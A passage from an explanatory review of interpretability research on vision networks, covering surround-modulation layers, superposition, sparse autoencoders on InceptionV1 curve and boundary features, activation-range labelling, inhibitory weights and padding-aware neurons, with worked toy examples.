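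However, the gain from surround modulation is less certain than the 2019 figures suggest. When Babaiee and colleagues tested the method on their own selection of ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from a baseline of 40.8% to 38.1%. Replacing the kernel with their own on-centre version raised accuracy to 41.9%. The benefit evidently depends on details of the kernel and the network.

One push-pull variant happens to show how much scores may vary by chance. If k′ is the same size as k and α is 1, the two terms add up to k ∗ x, the output of an ordinary convolution before ReLU. The usual WideResNet has no ReLU directly after its first convolution, so this variant should be equivalent to the original. In one comparison on noisy images, however, it scored 44.1% and the original scored 40.6%, so a difference of 3.5 points may be due to chance in training. Networks with enlarged pull kernels scored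 between 52.0% and 58.9%, a gain too large to dismiss as chance.

These gains don't show that ordinary networks rely on similar neurons. If a network already had good contrast detectors and depended on them, adding more might bring no gain. A large gain could mean that the ordinary network lacked such neurons, or that it had them but gave them little weight. A built-in layer also changes what every later layer learns, so the final network differs from the ordinary one in more than the added layer.

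The 2021 study suggests that its ordinary networks lacked these neurons. When Babaiee and colleagues gave a network the same two-path layout but started the kernels at random values, it reached only 41.3%. They conclude that a network cannot learn the centre-surround structure unless someone supplies it. That conclusion is too general, because Babaiee's later work found many centre-surround kernels in depthwise networks trained on all of ImageNet. The small networks may have had too few photographs to learn from.

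Depthwise networks can also perform well when all their depthwise kernels are supplied rather than learned. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* reports a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny whose depthwise kernels were fixed at eight shapes calculated from formulas. With its other weights trained on ImageNet, the network reached 82.5% accuracy, almost the same as with eight shapes taken from trained networks. This shows that such kernels are sufficient for good performance, but it doesn't establish that a network that learned its own kernels depends on them.

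*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* provides more direct evidence, because its replacement experiment altered networks that had already learned their kernels. They kept most of their accuracy with the eight selected shapes but almost none with eight random ones, so they depend on the shapes of their kernels taken together. The experiment changed every depthwise layer at once, so it cannot show how much any single contrast-detecting neuron contributes.

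## Is a single neuron the right thing to look for?

A single neuron is not always the right thing to look for, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a network may spread one pattern over many neurons. A neuron-by-neuron search can therefore mislabel some neurons and miss some patterns. Researchers have found curve and boundary features in InceptionV1 that match no single neuron, but most of the evidence consists of examples.

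### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a network stores two features, "boundary" and "fur", in the same pair of neurons:

neuron 1 = 2 · boundary + fur

neuron 2 = boundary + 2 · fur

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a smooth object | 2 | 1 |
| Fur with no boundary | 1 | 2 |
| Boundary of a furry animal | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons respond most to the furry boundary, so anyone who looked only at their top images would call them both fur-boundary detectors. But a later layer can compute (2 · neuron 1 − neuron 2)/3, which gives 1, 0 and 1 for the three pictures and so signals the boundary perfectly. The network's boundary detector is therefore a direction in activation space, not a single neuron.

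Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds in several distinct contexts. One explanation is superposition, which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes as a layer having more features than neurons, so that the features' directions overlap. For example, two neurons can't fully separate three features. If one neuron responded to fur, the other to boundaries, and printed text raised both equally, activations of 3 and 3 could mean either a furry boundary or a lot of text. The network can tolerate this overlap if each feature is rare, because two rare features seldom occur together.

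### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder relies on that rarity to find the directions. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. Let x be the list of activations of all neurons in a layer at one position. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

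Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and training sets eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b. In one common form, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second penalizes every active feature, so a feature should be active only if it improves the copy enough to offset the penalty, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains.

The penalty can also lead to the wrong description. In the example, the boundary and fur directions each have length √5, so describing the activations 3 and 3 as a furry boundary gives a penalty of 2√5 ≈ 4.47 times λ. Describing them as three units of text along the direction (1, 1) gives a penalty of 3√2 ≈ 4.24 times λ. The text description has the lower penalty even if the picture shows a dog. An autoencoder's features therefore depend partly on the assumption that features are rare and on the value of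 λ.

### What neurons miss in early InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, which Olah's team had sorted into families. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as the neurons it covered. Most positions in a photograph produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring those with strong activations. To interpret a feature, Gorton used feature visualisation and photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation, rather than only the images that activated it most.

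Gorton repeated the earlier curve test with artificial drawings. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons in mixed3b. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons, and the report's tuning curves show several of these gaps filled. The report doesn't give the total number of new curve features.

Gorton also examined mixed3b's neuron 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Raising λ weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the two single-curve features. This result fits Gorton's earlier suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. It also shows that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

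Two other examples concern contrast and boundaries directly:

- Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah's team could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex striped patterns.
- Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. It appeared to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature with the same orientation.

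Neuron 376 resembles the invented example above. A neuron-by-neuron search would have found a boundary detector here, but with a misleading preference for fur. But as with the boundary neurons, there is no measurement of how often the feature responds to shadows or stripes rather than boundaries.

Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and doesn't claim to have shown systematically that the examples are typical. From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Gorton trained autoencoders on only one branch in each of the last two layers studied, so they couldn't capture some features. A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that many features draw on several branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch.

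### Later work on convolutional networks

Much of the later work on images, such as *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses vision transformers. A few studies still use InceptionV1.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) adapted the autoencoder to find features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another. The adapted autoencoder used the activations at one point of an image to predict the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). A curve feature returned to its starting pattern only after a full turn, and a line feature did so after half a turn. The features in mixed3b also formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had proposed, and the clusters were clearer than with an ordinary autoencoder. This gives some support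 to the families, but the measure of distance between features ignored rotation and reflection, which would pull the members of such a family together.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. Bozoukov found features for colours, animal parts and kinds of dog, but did not test contrast or border neurons. Some features in mixed4b and mixed4c seemed to respond only to animals on the left or right side of the picture. If so, they need information about position, and zero padding is a likely source. Repeating the test with reflect padding would help to check whether the information comes from zero padding.

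*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a 2026 blog post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, also covers curve detectors. Their method looks for blocks of several directions that become active together, instead of single directions. In InceptionV1, the method put curves of every orientation into one block, whose activations change smoothly as a curve rotates. On this view, the neurons and Gorton's features are both samples from one continuous range of orientations, and a "missing" curve detector is an orientation that none of the neurons represents.

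They also found that parts of the block vary at different rates as a curve rotates. If θ is the angle between the curve and a reference orientation, one part follows cos θ and another follows cos 2θ. The table shows both parts and two possible mixtures of them, before ReLU.

| Response | θ = 0° | θ = 90° | θ = 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| cos 2θ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ½ cos θ + cos 2θ | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
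| cos θ + cos 2θ | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A neuron that follows cos 2θ responds equally to curves facing opposite ways. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of neurons repeat every 180°. The third row would also explain the weak response to opposite curves that Olah's team saw in conv2d2 and mixed3a. The last row would explain its absence in mixed3b, though neither explanation appears in the post.

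Goodfire, the company that published the post, had reported earlier that no single autoencoder feature captures a whole curved set of activations, but that a group of features can together reconstruct it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also question whether separate directions suit concepts that vary continuously. If separate directions don't suit them, any count of the curve detectors in a layer, whether of neurons or features, depends partly on the method.

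### What a neuron responds to below its peak

Researchers who study single neurons can still describe them more fully. Network Dissection labels a neuron by its highest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled the whole range of activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

They collected all of a neuron's non-zero activations on a set of annotated pictures and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into five ranges. For each range, they marked the pixels where the activation fell within it. They then looked for the combination of three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, that overlapped best with the marked pixels. A shortcut for estimating the overlap reduced the average number of combinations they had to check in full from 39,656 to 129 per neuron.

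Some labels were nearly meaningless, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks received such labels at every level of activation, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as a sign that the neuron is not responding to anything specific in that activation range, and they call the range unspecialised. The table gives the average overlap for the last layer of ResNet-18, and the share of unspecialised ranges among 128 neurons in each of two networks.

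| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU), ResNet-18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Unspecialised, ResNet-18, after ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unspecialised, DenseNet-161, no ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The overlap is highest for the least informative labels, because three common colours cover much of almost any picture. In ResNet-18, the three upper activation ranges nearly always had specific labels, so a neuron's moderate activations also carry information. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

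La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, compared with 31% in an earlier study that considered only the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. The increase may also come largely from having more labels to compare. If each of five activation ranges had an independent 31% chance of adding something unrelated, 84% of neurons would have at least one such range. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that moderate activations are less orderly than strong ones.

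The DenseNet row has a different pattern because that layer has no ReLU, so activations can be negative. The unspecialised activations there are those near zero, in the middle of the range. The most negative activations have specific labels as often as the most positive, so at least in that layer, the inputs that suppress a neuron are as specific as those that excite it.

### What suppresses a neuron

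Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) write in the conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. They argue that explanations such as "an eye detector is built from curves" leave out what those weights do. In their theory, each feature has an "inhibitory surround", a set of other patterns that the negative weights prevent from activating it.

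Suppose that V measures vertical lines, H measures horizontal ones, and a neuron outputs max(0, V − H).

| Picture | V − H | Output | Output without the negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grid of both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horizontal lines | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative weight makes the neuron selective, since without it the neuron would respond to grids as well. But a search for the picture that minimises the output would not reveal this, because ReLU turns the negative response to horizontal lines into 0, which is also the output for a blank picture. The inhibition shows only when something else excites the neuron at the same time. Hamblin and colleagues tested their account by disabling inhibitory connections, but the abstract gives no numbers and doesn't single out contrast or boundary neurons. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation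 by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, also study how positive and negative weights affect what networks represent.

Neurons in the brain are easier to study in this respect if they fire steadily without a stimulus, because their activity can then fall as well as rise. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in area V1 and 394 in V4 of macaque monkeys. They trained digital twins, as in the mouse study of two-part neurons, and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that the twins predicted well. They used the twins to predict each of these neurons' responses to 1.2 million photographs.

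Many neurons responded in a graded way to most images instead of strongly to a few. For these neurons, the least activating images resembled one another about as closely as the most activating ones did. In V1, the two sets could differ in orientation, fineness of detail or texture. The least activating images for simulated complex cells showed no such pattern, and those for simulated simple cells showed only the preferred pattern with its light and dark stripes shifted.

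For the graded neurons in V4, an image's similarity to the two sets explained 23% of the variation in predicted responses on average, compared with 4% with random images in place of both sets. Replacing either set alone also made the predictions worse. But for neurons that responded strongly to only a few images, the least activating images barely improved the predictions.

The team found the same general pattern in 1,074 neurons recorded from three visual areas in mice. Most of these results are predictions, but recorded responses to a small set of test images confirmed that the twins could identify images that pushed the graded neurons below their resting activity. The team equalised the images' RMS contrast within each receptive field, but acknowledges that this may not remove every effect of contrast on suppression.

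### Describing a contrast neuron by a pair of patterns

A contrast neuron computes a difference, so its preferred pattern is only half of the description. Let each term below be 1 if the texture is present on that side and 0 if it is not:

neuron A = max(0, 1 + fine left − fine right)

neuron B = max(0, 1 + fine left − coarse left)

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on the left, blank on the right | 2 | 2 |
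| Fine texture on both sides | 1 | 2 |
| Fine texture on the right only | 0 | 1 |
| Coarse texture on the left only | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | 1 | 1 |

The first picture activates both neurons most strongly, so a researcher who saw only that picture could take both for boundary detectors. The neurons differ in which pictures suppress them. Neuron A compares the two sides, so the reverse arrangement suppresses it. Neuron B is affected only by the left side, and coarse texture there suppresses it. The seventh blur-selective neuron that Entezari and Bair found in AlexNet behaves more like neuron A, since the opposite arrangement of blur and detail suppressed it.

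For some padding aware neurons, such as neuron 41 in ResNet-50, the rejected pattern is the image border itself.

Both invented neurons have a bias of 1, so they produce an output on a blank picture, and a suppressive pattern can reduce that output. If the bias is zero or less, a ReLU hides the suppression, and the researcher has to read the activation before the ReLU or present the two patterns together.

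### The case for single neurons

ReLU gives neurons a special status among directions. If two neurons have values of 1 and −1, ReLU changes them to 1 and 0. If it acted on their sum and difference instead, which are 0 and 2, it would change nothing. Neurons are therefore not an arbitrary unit of description, but this doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. In the example of boundaries and fur, every activation is positive, so ReLU leaves the mixture unchanged.

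Researchers can also examine a neuron without training another model. An autoencoder's features depend on the penalty, the number of features and the sample of positions used to train it. Many of these features may also be useless. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million features were active.

Some individual neurons are reliable feature detectors. Several of Gorton's curve features closely matched neurons that Olah's team had already identified. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that hand-built curve neurons respond much like the natural ones across a range of curvatures and orientations. High-low frequency detectors appear at similar depths in several networks. Neurons like these are a sound starting point, though the list is incomplete.

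### Which contrast and border neurons researchers have tested

The objection has been tested most thoroughly on curve detectors, where the neurons turned out to be real detectors but not a complete set. For brightness gradients, colour contrast and object boundaries, the evidence is a few examples from InceptionV1. No comparable test seems to exist for border ownership or for neurons' responses to global contrast.

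There doesn't appear to be one for padding-aware neurons either, and the sampling in existing studies is poorly suited to finding them. The group crosscoder used activations only from inside a circle, to avoid edge effects when the image rotated. Even the largest circle that fits in a square map reaches each side only near that side's midpoint. The other two InceptionV1 studies favoured positions with strong activations, which may not include the border.

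Simple read-outs can recover position from a whole layer, so border information could be spread across many neurons that each fail the test of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues. The estimate that about 2% of the neurons examined are padding aware would then miss this information. To check, one could train an autoencoder on activations from every position in the map, then apply their comparison of border and centre to its features instead of the neurons. Features that passed with zero padding but failed with reflect padding would be border detectors, and their weights would show how many neurons each one involves.
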